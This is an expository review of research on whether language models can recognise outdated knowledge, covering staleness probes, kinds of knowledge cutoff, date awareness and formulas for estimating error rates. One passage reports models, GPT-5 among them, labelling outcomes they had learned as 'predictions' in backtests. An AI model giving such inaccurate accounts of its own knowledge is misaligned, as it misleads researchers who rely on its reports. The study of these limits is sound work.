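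We can estimate how this affects the averages by assuming that Llama 2's unanalysed wrong answers had the same average entropy as confabulations, 2.93, and that answers naming a former holder averaged 1.99 whether or not the fact had changed.

| Llama 2's answers | Assumed entropy | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.12 | 279 | – |
| Former holder | 1.99 | 130 | 355 |
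| Other wrong answers | 2.93 | 1,611 | 864 |
| Average entropy | | 2.62 | 2.66 |

The two averages are almost equal, so entropy would barely help distinguish changed facts from unchanged ones, even though it is lowest for correct answers, higher for outdated ones and highest for invented ones. This is only a rough illustration, because the counts cover questions about all years while the AUROCs cover only the years after the cutoff, and the assumed entropies are averages that may not fit Llama 2.

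Elbadry and colleagues conclude that methods based on uncertainty cannot detect change "by construction", but their results support a weaker claim. The models they tested had not learned most of the facts in the test, and uncertainty about those facts outweighed any difference due to change. The study gives no AUROC for separating correct answers from answers that used to be correct, which is the more relevant comparison for people who ask about subjects a model has learned well.

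### What the probe may be detecting

The logical limit also applies to the probe. If a coach lost his job after the training data ended, no activation can contain that news, so the probe's AUROC of 0.95 must come from something that predicts change. The year in the question is an obvious candidate, because most posts still have the same holder one year after the cutoff and fewer do after three years.

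The researchers noticed part of this problem and call it the calendar-token confound. A question about 2014 cannot have a changed answer for a model trained up to 2022, so a probe could score well from the year alone. They therefore repeated the training and testing using only questions about years after each model's cutoff, and the AUROC fell by 0.07 on average. They treat this drop as the most the year could have contributed. But for the older models, the remaining questions still cover several years, and a later year still makes a change more likely.

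The kind of fact is another clue to whether it has changed. Teams change coaches often, while companies usually keep the same owners for longer. The following invented example, with 100 questions in each row, shows how useful these two clues could be on their own.

| Question | Share changed since the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Who coaches the team, three years after the cutoff? | 80% |
| Who coaches the team, one year after the cutoff? | 40% |
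| Who owns the company, three years after the cutoff? | 15% |
| Who owns the company, one year after the cutoff? | 5% |

A person who had never heard of any of these teams or companies could rank the questions in this order and get an AUROC of 0.84, which is within the range of the probe's results. Testing the probe on held-out facts does not prevent this, because the same four kinds of fact and the same years appear in both the training and test sets.

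Models represent internally whether a fact can change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested six models with 7 billion parameters each on 35 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or an athlete's team. A linear probe distinguished mutable from immutable facts with 74% to 89% accuracy, even for kinds of fact that were not in its training data. A classifier given only the wording reached 60% to 64%. How often a subject appears in Wikipedia did not explain the difference either.

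Elbadry and colleagues traced the year's influence through the network. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, copied activations from one to the other, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the early layers, copying activations affected the answer only at the year's own position in the text. By the later layers, the year's influence had moved to the name of the organisation or to the position just before the answer. The probe reads activations at the start of the answer, so it very likely has access to the year.

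How long someone has held a job could be a third clue. If a model has learned that a coach was appointed in 2016, it could infer that he has probably left by 2025. This would be the most valuable of the three clues because it is specific to the particular fact and adds information that can't be guessed from the type of fact.

The pattern across models fits this explanation. The probe did best on Llama 2, which has the earliest cutoff and therefore the widest range of later years. It did worst on the three models with a cutoff of June 2024, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85. This is only weak evidence, because a later cutoff also leaves fewer changed facts to train the probe on.

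Elbadry and colleagues show that the direction their probe uses has little in common with the directions for correctness and uncertainty. The cosine between any two of these directions is at most 0.14, where 0 means perpendicular, and removing the other two directions from the activations barely affects the probe. This is good evidence that the probe is not an indirect measure of confidence, but it does not show what the probe does measure. The year in a question is largely unrelated to how much a model has learned about a football club, so a probe that relied on the year would also appear independent of confidence. Also, in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

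The researchers also compared two kinds of answer that name a former holder of a post: stale recall, where the fact had changed since the cutoff, and anachronisms, where it had not. The probe scored stale recall clearly higher in all six models, which shows that it does more than detect when a model names someone from the past. But the questions in the two groups may also differ in the years and kinds of post they cover.

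The study doesn't report a baseline classifier that sees only the year and the kind of fact, which would help settle the matter. A stricter test would compare posts of the same kind, in the same year, whose holders had been in office equally long by the cutoff. If the probe could still identify which posts had since changed holders, its signal would have come from either early signs of the change in the training text, such as reports of a coach under pressure, or text from after the stated cutoff.

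Some of the facts labeled as changed after training may have changed while the training data still covered them, because the labels depend on each model's exact cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues give Mistral's cutoff as September 2023, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that Mistral does not publish one. Pęzik and colleagues also found that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training.

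### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues addressed the objection that the probe responds only to the text of the question by putting identical questions to pairs of models. The questions were about facts that changed after one model's cutoff but before the other's. For example, a team might have appointed a new coach in 2023, after Llama 2's cutoff but before Gemma 2's. Across 12 pairs of models, the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. Since both models in a pair received the same text, the researchers conclude that the difference must come from the models' knowledge.

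However, each model has its own probe, which the researchers trained with labels based on that model's cutoff. A simple rule that uses no language model could score each question by subtracting September 2022 from the year in the question, and a second rule could subtract June 2024 instead. The first rule would give the higher score on every question, but it would not have detected a coaching change after September 2022, because neither rule contains any information about coaches. Asking the models identical questions therefore does not control for the distance between the year in the question and each model's cutoff.

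The comparison does rule out the explanation that the probes respond to some feature of the question in the same way for every model. The two rules also cannot easily explain one of the results. The later model's probe almost never indicated a change when the earlier model's did not, and it usually stayed below the threshold altogether. For a question about 2026, a rule based on the year should often predict a change for both models. The later model may have learned that the coach was newly appointed and inferred from the short time in office that a departure was unlikely. But the published results do not separate questions about years after both cutoffs from the rest, so we cannot tell how much of the effect remains for those questions.

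The largest comparison, between Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, used 985 questions. A fifth of the collection is only about 700, so this comparison apparently included facts used to train the probes. The scores for those facts could partly reflect memorised labels.

### Whether a signal of change can be put to use

Even if the probe has found real forecasts of change, the models do not seem to use them. Elbadry and colleagues estimated a direction for staleness from questions about heads of government and removed it from the activations. This changed none of 300 answers in Llama 2 and between 4% and 9% of answers in three other models. When the researchers instead strengthened the direction to about the size of the activations, the outdated name became less likely relative to the current one. The same happened with some answers that were not outdated, so they interpret the direction as competition between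 possible holders of the post.

A system could also use the probe externally to decide when to search for newer information. The paper claims that this gives comparable accuracy with fewer searches, but includes no such experiment in its results or appendix. No one seems to have independently replicated the study yet.

Zhang and Choi ran an experiment of this kind in 2023, using their predicted durations. Their system consulted an updated copy of Wikipedia when it estimated at least a 50% chance that the fact had changed, and otherwise answered from T5's memory. It used Wikipedia for 46% of the 322 questions, and its overall accuracy was 20.5%. Accuracy was 19.6% when it always consulted Wikipedia and 17.4% when it never did. The advantage over always searching is only about three correct answers, so the benefit is fewer searches. The duration model needed only the question and T5's answer,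 without access to T5's activations.

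## Does a model know when its knowledge ends?

To judge how likely a fact is to have changed, a model needs to know how old its information is. Zhang and Choi supplied this number themselves when they adjusted T5's confidence for the passage of time. A model working alone has to subtract one date from another:

$$\text{age of its knowledge} = \text{today's date} - \text{date when its knowledge ends}.$$

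Suppose a model's information about the town pool ends in March 2024, and someone asks in October 2026 when the pool closes. The information is then 31 months old. If the model assumes it is still early 2024, it will have no reason to add a warning and will underestimate how many of its other beliefs are out of date.

A model can't easily find today's date or the date its training text ends. It can only get today's date from the prompt or a tool, because the training text ended earlier. The end date is hard to find because the training text spans many years, is mostly undated, and contains nothing that marks where it ends.

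### Four kinds of cutoff

People use "cutoff" for at least four different dates:

- the stated cutoff, which the developer publishes;
- the self-reported cutoff, which the model gives when someone asks for it;
- the end of the model's claims, after which it mostly stops claiming to know particular facts;
- the effective cutoff, after which tests show that its factual knowledge falls away.

A model's knowledge can end well before its stated cutoff. Meta gives a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, which it released in December 2024, and the model reports the same date. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on dated financial facts and found that it claimed to know facts up to early 2023, while its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. Pęzik and colleagues found that its knowledge of general news lasted until September 2023.

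A developer may state two cutoffs for one model, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff". For Fable 5.1 itself, both dates are June 2026.

### Measuring the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff". They defined it separately for each source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model fits best. They measured fit by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens on which the model has the loss $L$ from pretraining,

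$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}.$$

The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and looked for the month whose versions gave each model the lowest average perplexity. For three models trained on the Pile, an open dataset that contains a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, that month was March 2020. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

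A search of the training data showed why. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose newest collections still contain old copies. Developers remove duplicates with software that misses many near-copies, including some that differ only in spacing.

Effective cutoffs therefore vary by subject. Newspaper articles accumulate over time but rarely change, and for *New York Times* articles, the effective cutoffs of the models tested matched the end of their web data. When an owner keeps revising a page, the training data can contain more old copies than current ones, so a model with a 2023 cutoff might have learned the pool's 2019 hours. The best-fitting version shows only when most of the text dates from, and a model may still have learned some newer facts.

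This method needs the model's token probabilities, which many companies keep private. Pęzik and colleagues scored the model's answers instead. Their benchmark, LLMLagBench, has 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven per week. They chose questions whose answers were hard to predict, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm finds the dates at which the average score drops abruptly. The table shows some of the results.

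| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Drops in score | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Late 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

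Models tended to report cutoffs that were too early. The researchers found a cutoff date published by the developer for 23 of the 35 models. Seventeen of these models reported an earlier date, and the other six reported the same one. Several models from different developers gave September 2021, the cutoff of an early ChatGPT model. They may have picked this up from the many ChatGPT replies on the web.

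The knowledge cutoff a model gives seems largely unrelated to how readily it answers questions about later events. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as 2021, yet it attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after September 2023, by which point its score had already fallen sharply.

Many models had two drops, which Pęzik and colleagues tentatively attribute to different phases of training. But 11 models from nine developers had a drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine ended a training phase at nearly the same time. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or a source of text that many developers use had less material from then on.

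Refusals also complicate the measurement, because a model may decline a question it could answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a possible example. When asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, GPT-4o replied that it had no record of a meeting. When the prompt stated that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The paper cautions that this could have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

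### Which year a model answers from

A model can also give an older fact even when it has learned a newer one. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared each model's answers with the correct ones for every year. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019.

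The researchers then trained Llama 2 further on questions paired with their 2022 answers. They chose the 5,000 questions on which the model's own attempts came closest to those answers, to change which facts it used without teaching it many new ones. On new questions that didn't mention a year, the training improved its score against the 2022 answers by up to 62%. Llama 2 had evidently already learned many newer facts that it did not give by default.

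This may explain some of the answers that Elbadry and colleagues called stale recall, such as naming a football coach who had left before the cutoff. If the newer fact is in the weights, a model could in principle detect its own outdated answers of this kind without outside information.

### How models guess today's date

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) measured which year a model treats as the present in two ways. One used verb tense. If a model continues "In 1960 there" with "was", it treats 1960 as the past. The researchers tried one year after another and took the first for which present and future forms were more likely than past forms as the model's current year. In 13 models that had only been pretrained, this year was on average within 10 months of the end of the training data.

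The researchers also asked models directly for the current year. A small pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, gave answers that varied widely with the wording of the question. After further training on example conversations, it always answered 2023, the latest year in its training data. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations, it answered 2223. The year a model gives therefore depends heavily on the conversations used to train it as an assistant.

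Both measures suggest that a model without a date in its prompt will place the present near the end of its training data. The calculated age of its knowledge is then close to zero, however long people have been using the model. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that larger models form a reference point in time without being told to and judge the distance between years relative to it.

Putting the date in the prompt can get a model to state the right year, but its verb tenses often don't match that year. A version of OLMo 2 1B trained with such prompts repeated the given year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250, but its tenses matched the year in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and newer model, repeated every year correctly, and its tenses matched in 53% of cases.

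It is unclear how much this matters for factual questions. The preference for "was" or "will" after a given year may be little more than a grammatical habit, and a model that can repeat today's date can also subtract its training cutoff from that date. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test whether models that knew the date were better at warning that a fact might be outdated.

### Testing claims of knowledge on financial facts

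Qian and colleagues compared all four kinds of cutoff on the same models in October 2026. They were concerned about backtesting, in which researchers ask a model to "predict" past events and check its predictions. The results are misleading if the model already learned the outcomes in training.

Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures (such as inflation and mortgage rates), 540 month-end share prices, and 333 interest-rate outcomes at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, before any revisions.

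Each fact appears in four separate prompts:

1. A plain question, such as what US inflation was in June 2023, with four possible values. The values are about one typical monthly change apart. Questions about the Federal Reserve have three options: it raised, lowered or kept its rate.
2. A recall question that lists every value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a best guess. The model thus chooses an answer and a claim about its knowledge together.
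3. A prediction question, with similar pairs of options for outcomes that the model already knows and outcomes that it is predicting.
4. The same prediction question, with an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

A model could answer many of these questions correctly without remembering the fact. For 47% of the numerical facts, choosing the value closest to last month's gives the right answer, so the researchers left these facts out when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers averaged accuracy over the three outcomes, and always choosing "unchanged" scores only one third. After these controls, 1,340 facts remain, and random guessing would be right on about 27% of them.

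The next table gives accuracy on the plain questions for these controlled facts. The claims come from the recall questions, and their overall rate covers all 2,226 facts.

| Model | Right overall | Claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
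| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38% of the full sample. Comparing these percentages exaggerates the difference because they cover different sets of facts. We can calculate from other figures in the paper that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, which is still far below its accuracy. The two small Qwen models had the opposite problem. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts but did little better than chance.

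The researchers estimated when each model's knowledge and claims ended by finding the last quarter before they fell below a threshold roughly halfway down from their 2015–2020 level.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Claims end | Financial knowledge ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sept 2024 | Oct 2024 | 3rd quarter 2024 | 3rd quarter 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None published | July 2024 | 4th quarter 2024 | 3rd quarter 2024 |
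| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 2nd quarter 2023 | 1st quarter 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | 1st quarter 2023 | 2nd quarter 2021 |

GPT-5 did very well at recognising when its knowledge ended. All four dates agree closely, and it disclaimed knowledge of nearly all of the 231 controlled facts from after that point. It did worse on facts from before the cutoff, disclaiming knowledge of 46% of them even though it got 75% of those disclaimed facts right.

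Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. It stopped in the same quarter that LLMLagBench shows the first drop in its knowledge of general news. Its claims may have reflected its knowledge of the period as a whole, even though it had learned little about the period's prices and interest rates. This is a conjecture based on one model.

These dates depend partly on the threshold. A less strict threshold moved the estimates for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by at most one quarter and left Llama's gap at six or seven quarters. But it widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, so the close agreement for GPT-4o is uncertain. The researchers also ran each prompt only once.

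None of these models is the newest from its developer. The study did not test any models from Anthropic, which now lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all its current models, almost two years after GPT-5's. Newer models may judge their own knowledge better or worse than the ones tested.

### Does choosing the right value count as knowing it?

One objection to these results is that picking a value from four options takes less knowledge than producing it. GPT-5 chose $55.51 as the closing price of Intel shares in January 2021 but also stated that it did not know the price. If it had learned only that the shares traded at about $55 that winter, both the choice and the disclaimer were reasonable.

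Guessing alone can't explain the results. On facts from after its knowledge ended, GPT-5 was right 33% of the time, which suggests how well it does by guessing. Suppose it has useful information about a share $k$ of the earlier facts that it disclaimed, gets all of those right, and guesses the rest with the same 33% success. Then

$$k + 0.33\,(1-k) = 0.75,$$

so $k$ is about 0.63. GPT-5 would have had useful information about nearly two thirds of the facts that it said it did not know.

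However, that information may not have been the exact value. A model that remembers the prices for December and February can often pick January's price from four options. The controls do not rule this out, because they remove only the questions that can be answered from the previous month's value alone.

The differences between kinds of fact also support the objection. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of the share prices but chose the right price 59% of the time. For the Federal Reserve's decisions, which don't require remembering an exact figure, all four of the larger models claimed to know a share much closer to their accuracy. Models seem to deny knowing a fact mainly when knowing it would require a precise number.

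Many of the disclaimers on share prices were therefore probably defensible, but the models' claims only imperfectly predicted which answers were right. If we treat each claim as a yes-or-no signal, the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.7 for GPT-5 on facts from before its knowledge ended. A model with only two options cannot express partial knowledge, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that percentages or free-form replies might give different results. Asking GPT-5 for the price without listing possible answers would show how often it could produce the right one.

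The objection makes little difference for backtesting, because even approximate knowledge of the outcome is enough to spoil a forecasting test. Discarding the facts that GPT-5 claimed to know would not fix this, since it was still right 75% of the time on the rest.

### Answering as of an earlier date

Researchers who run backtests often tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. When Qian and colleagues did this, GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome 1% of the time, down from 39%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also nearly stopped claiming to know outcomes, without becoming less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 made this claim more often, up from 37% to 46% of the time.

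This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the instruction invites the model to play a role. Someone pretending that it is 31 December 2020 should say that they do not know January's share prices. But GPT-5 did not ignore what it had learned about January, as the role also required. It labelled 99% of its answers about the period it knew as predictions, and 82% of these were right. Its accuracy was 39% for the period after its knowledge ended. A researcher who believed the labels would greatly overestimate the model's ability to forecast.

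## Can a model estimate how much of its knowledge is wrong or out of date?

A model might be able to estimate what share of its beliefs is out of date, even though nothing inside it can reveal whether a particular fact has changed since training. Similarly, a life insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. If a model labels ten true beliefs as false and ten false ones as true, the errors cancel out and its estimate of the number of false beliefs is still right.

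### Calculating the share of wrong beliefs

Suppose that a belief was right with probability $a$ when the training data ended, and that facts of its kind change at a constant rate $r$ per year. To find the chance that the fact survives $t$ years, divide that time into $n$ short intervals. The fact survives each one with a probability of about $1 - rt/n$, so it survives all of them with probability

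$$\left(1 - \frac{rt}{n}\right)^{n} \to e^{-rt} \quad \text{as } n \text{ grows.}$$

The belief is right today if it was right at the start and the fact has not changed since. The chance that it is wrong is therefore

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - a\,e^{-rt}.$$

At $t = 0$ this is $1 - a$, the share of errors the model had from the beginning. At a rate of 1 per year, about 63% of facts change within a year, some of them more than once. Facts with a rate of 0.2 last five years on average.

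The next table applies the formula to 100 beliefs with invented change rates. In each group, 95% of the beliefs were right when training ended.

| Kind of belief | Number | Changes per year | Wrong at the start | Wrong after half a year | Wrong after 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, such as birthplaces | 60 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Slow, such as who runs a company | 30 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
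| Fast, such as a pool's opening hours | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| All | 100 | | 5 | about 11 | about 20 |

After a year and a half, about 20% of the beliefs are wrong. A model with the exact values of $a$ and every change rate would estimate about 11% if it assumed that only half a year had passed. This mistake is likely when the prompt contains no date. A model can also overestimate the elapsed time by reporting too early a cutoff, as Pęzik and colleagues found for many models.

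The estimate also depends on how the change rates are distributed, not only on their average. The 100 beliefs change at an average rate of 0.16 per year. Applying that rate to all of them gives 25% wrong after 1.5 years and 81% after ten years, while using separate rates gives 20% and 39%. The results differ because the average rate is also applied to the 60 permanent facts, which never change.

### Facts that change back or follow a timetable

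The formula assumes that once a fact has changed, the old answer stays wrong. But a footballer may leave a club and later return, and a model that missed both moves would be right again. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which builds test questions from facts that changed after a model's cutoff, has to exclude such cases. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) handles them by counting a fact as changed only if its true value now differs from its value at the cutoff.

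The effect can be large. Suppose a pool alternates between two closing times and switches at random, once a year on average. The chance that the original time applies after $t$ years is $(1 + e^{-2t})/2$. After 1.5 years this is 52%, whereas the simpler formula gives 22%.

A constant rate also poorly describes facts that change on a schedule, because it implies that the chance of a change does not depend on how long a fact has already been true. The host of the next Winter Olympics changes every four years, and a mayor is less likely to leave office just after an election than just before one.

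Zhang and Choi avoided part of this problem when they adjusted T5's confidence, because they did not assume a constant rate of change when predicting how long facts last. But for simplicity, they ignored the date each fact became true. They also warn that rates of change can vary over time. For example, the record for the world's tallest building is now broken more often than it used to be.

### Being wrong and being contradicted

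A model's contradiction rate can differ from the share of its beliefs that are wrong, because evidence misses some errors and is sometimes wrong itself. If $w$ is the share of beliefs that are wrong, $s$ is the share of those that the evidence exposes, and $m$ is the share of true beliefs that misleading evidence contradicts, then

$$\text{contradiction rate} = w\,s + (1-w)\,m.$$

Suppose a model has beliefs about the closing times of 1,000 pools, and 100 of those beliefs are wrong. A search finds the right time for 80 of those 100. It also finds outdated or mistaken pages that contradict 45 (5%) of the 900 true beliefs. The evidence therefore contradicts 125 beliefs, or 12.5%, although only 10% are wrong. More than a third of the contradicted beliefs are true, and 20 errors remain undetected.

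With poorer evidence, the contradiction rate can also be lower than the error rate. If the search exposed only 30 of the 100 errors, it would contradict 75 beliefs, or 7.5%. To predict how often it will be contradicted, a model must therefore estimate the quality of the evidence as well as its own error rate.

One can also work backwards from the contradictions to the errors, using

$$w = \frac{\text{contradiction rate} - m}{s - m}.$$

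In the pool example, this gives an error rate of (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. But someone has to independently check a sample of the beliefs to find $s$ and $m$, and that sample would already give an estimate of the error rate.

### Which beliefs to count

A model's error rate is meaningful only for a stated set of questions, because there is no natural list of everything a model believes. Such a list could include endless simple truths, such as that 7 is greater than 6 and 8 is greater than 7, which would push the error rate towards zero. Someone could also count a pool's opening hours as one belief or as seven, one for each day.

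The choice of questions can affect the error rate more than the quality of the model does. If the 100 beliefs in the earlier example were 20 permanent, 30 slow and 50 fast ones, 49% of them would be wrong after 1.5 years instead of 20%, even though the model would be just as good at each kind of question.

People may often ask chatbots about facts that change. Pletenev and colleagues collected real questions from users of an AI chat assistant for their EverGreenQA dataset. Most of these had answers that change over time, so the researchers added 1,449 synthetic questions with permanent answers to make the dataset more balanced. An error rate measured on encyclopaedia facts could therefore be much lower than the one users experience.

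Existing datasets allow rough estimates of real change rates, but only for the questions they contain. Of Zhang and Choi's 322 questions, 157 had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. If all 322 answers changed at the same constant rate, that rate would be about 0.22 per year, close to the slow group's rate in the example.

*HoH* (2025) takes its questions from article sentences that editors had recently changed, and tracks whether the answers change again. Over four months, between 2.4% and 4.0% of the existing questions needed a new answer each month. That is roughly 0.33 changes per question per year, if all the earlier questions stayed in the set. Both datasets select facts that are likely to change, so neither rate applies to a model's knowledge in general.

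### Whether models know which facts change

To use the formula, a model would at least need to distinguish mutable facts from permanent ones. Pletenev and colleagues tested 12 models on this with EverGreenQA, a dataset they published in May 2025. It has 4,757 questions in seven languages, including 1,270 for testing. Trained linguists labelled each question as evergreen (permanent) or mutable. The models received ten labelled examples, then classified each question with a yes or no.

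The researchers scored the labels by weighted F1. The F1 for each label combines how often the model is right when it uses that label with how often it uses the label when it should. The weighted score is an average of the two F1s that counts the more common label more heavily. Random labelling scores 0.64, presumably because one label is much more common than the other in the test set.

They also tested whether 11 of the models were less certain about mutable questions, using 200 questions of each kind. One of their two measures was the average entropy of the model's token probabilities.

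| Model | Weighted F1 when asked for the label | Correlation of entropy with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Phi-3 medium, 4k version | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 medium, 128k version | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Most models labelled the questions fairly well, though the two versions of Phi-3 did worse than random labelling. Uncertainty was a much weaker indicator, and its correlation with the label ranged from 0.17 to 0.35 across both measures and all 11 models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled questions best of the 12 models, but its entropy had one of the weakest correlations with the label. Evidently, a model can recognise that an answer may change without being less certain when it gives that answer.

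Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier for this task, and it scored 0.91. Adding its output to five measures of uncertainty only sometimes helped predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The best AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.70 on one set of questions but fell from 0.61 to 0.59 on another. Used alone, the classifier predicted correctness no better than chance, which is unsurprising because these tests used fixed answer keys that may be out of date.

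The older MuLan study did find lower confidence on mutable facts. Fierro and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the first token in the answer. Llama 2's confidence averaged 0.55 on permanent facts with one right answer and 0.28 on mutable facts. Some of this difference could arise because training text from different years gives different answers for the same mutable fact. For example, the text may list the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon as a Juventus player in one place and a Paris Saint-Germain player in another.

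The researchers therefore included permanent facts with several right answers, such as which countries border France. Llama 2's confidence on these was 0.41, still well above its confidence on mutable facts. In the chat version of Llama 2, the differences almost disappeared. Its confidence was 0.88 on permanent facts with one answer and 0.79 on mutable facts, although its accuracy scores were 56 and 32 out of 100. Training the model as an assistant may have made its confidence much less useful for identifying facts that could have changed.

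Most of the models also updated their answers more often for mutable facts than for permanent ones. When prompted to imagine that a fact had changed, Llama 2 gave the new answer for 73% of mutable facts and 57% of permanent facts that have only one answer. All the models in this 2024 study are now obsolete.

### From a label to a rate

Recognizing that a fact can change is not enough to tell how often it changes. In the example with 100 beliefs, suppose a model correctly identifies the 40 mutable beliefs but has no information about their change rates. It will estimate that 15% of its beliefs will be wrong after 1.5 years if it applies the slow rate to all 40, and 35% if it applies the fast rate.

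Predicting how long facts last is harder than labelling them. Zhang and Choi report that their systems came within three years of the true duration for 65% of facts, compared with 11% for a method that always guessed the average duration, but the average error was still about eight years. They trained separate systems for this task, so the results do not show what change rate a chat model would give if asked.

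A model may also fail to use what it knows about change. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search on people who had recently died or left office. When asked directly whether a person was still alive, the models nearly always found out. The paper also tested requests for recommendations that depended on the same fact but didn't mention the person. One request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword, when an obvious candidate, Tony Hoare, had died in March 2026.

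When the models used their own search tools at high reasoning effort, they were less accurate on these indirect requests than on direct questions, by a median of 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 points for people who had left office. Most failures on deaths occurred because the model never searched for whether the person was still alive. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. If so, a rough sense of how often facts change affects what models do, but they still did not check often enough, even for offices.

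### Predicting a total score

A few studies have asked models how many questions they would get right. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots 30 questions about life at an American university. One was whether the women's basketball team had a higher average grade than the men's. Each question had two possible answers, and the data behind the questions were not online. Participants predicted their scores beforehand, stated their confidence in each answer, and estimated their scores again afterwards. Each model took the test 100 times.

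| | Right answers out of 30 | Predicted before | Estimated after | AUROC of confidence in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 predicted almost exactly how many answers it would get right, but its confidence in individual answers barely indicated which ones were right. So a model can estimate its error rate well even when it can barely identify which answers are wrong.

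The result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. Blind guessing would give 15 right answers, so an estimate slightly above that would have been close to the actual score. The 100 attempts also used the same 30 questions, so they amount to little more than one test. Given the same information, ChatGPT-4o overestimated its score by more than six questions.

Other tests in the same paper show that the accuracy of such estimates depends heavily on the task. In a quiz of 22 general knowledge questions, the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.5 predicted 14.1 right answers and got 16.2. In a drawing game with 20 sketches, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would recognise ten. It recognised fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. Its estimate apparently reflected how well people or models usually do at such games rather than its own results.

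### Adding up confidence in single answers

A rate can also come from judgements about single questions. If a model gives a probability $\hat{p}_i$ of success on each of $N$ tasks, its implied success rate is the average,

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i.$$

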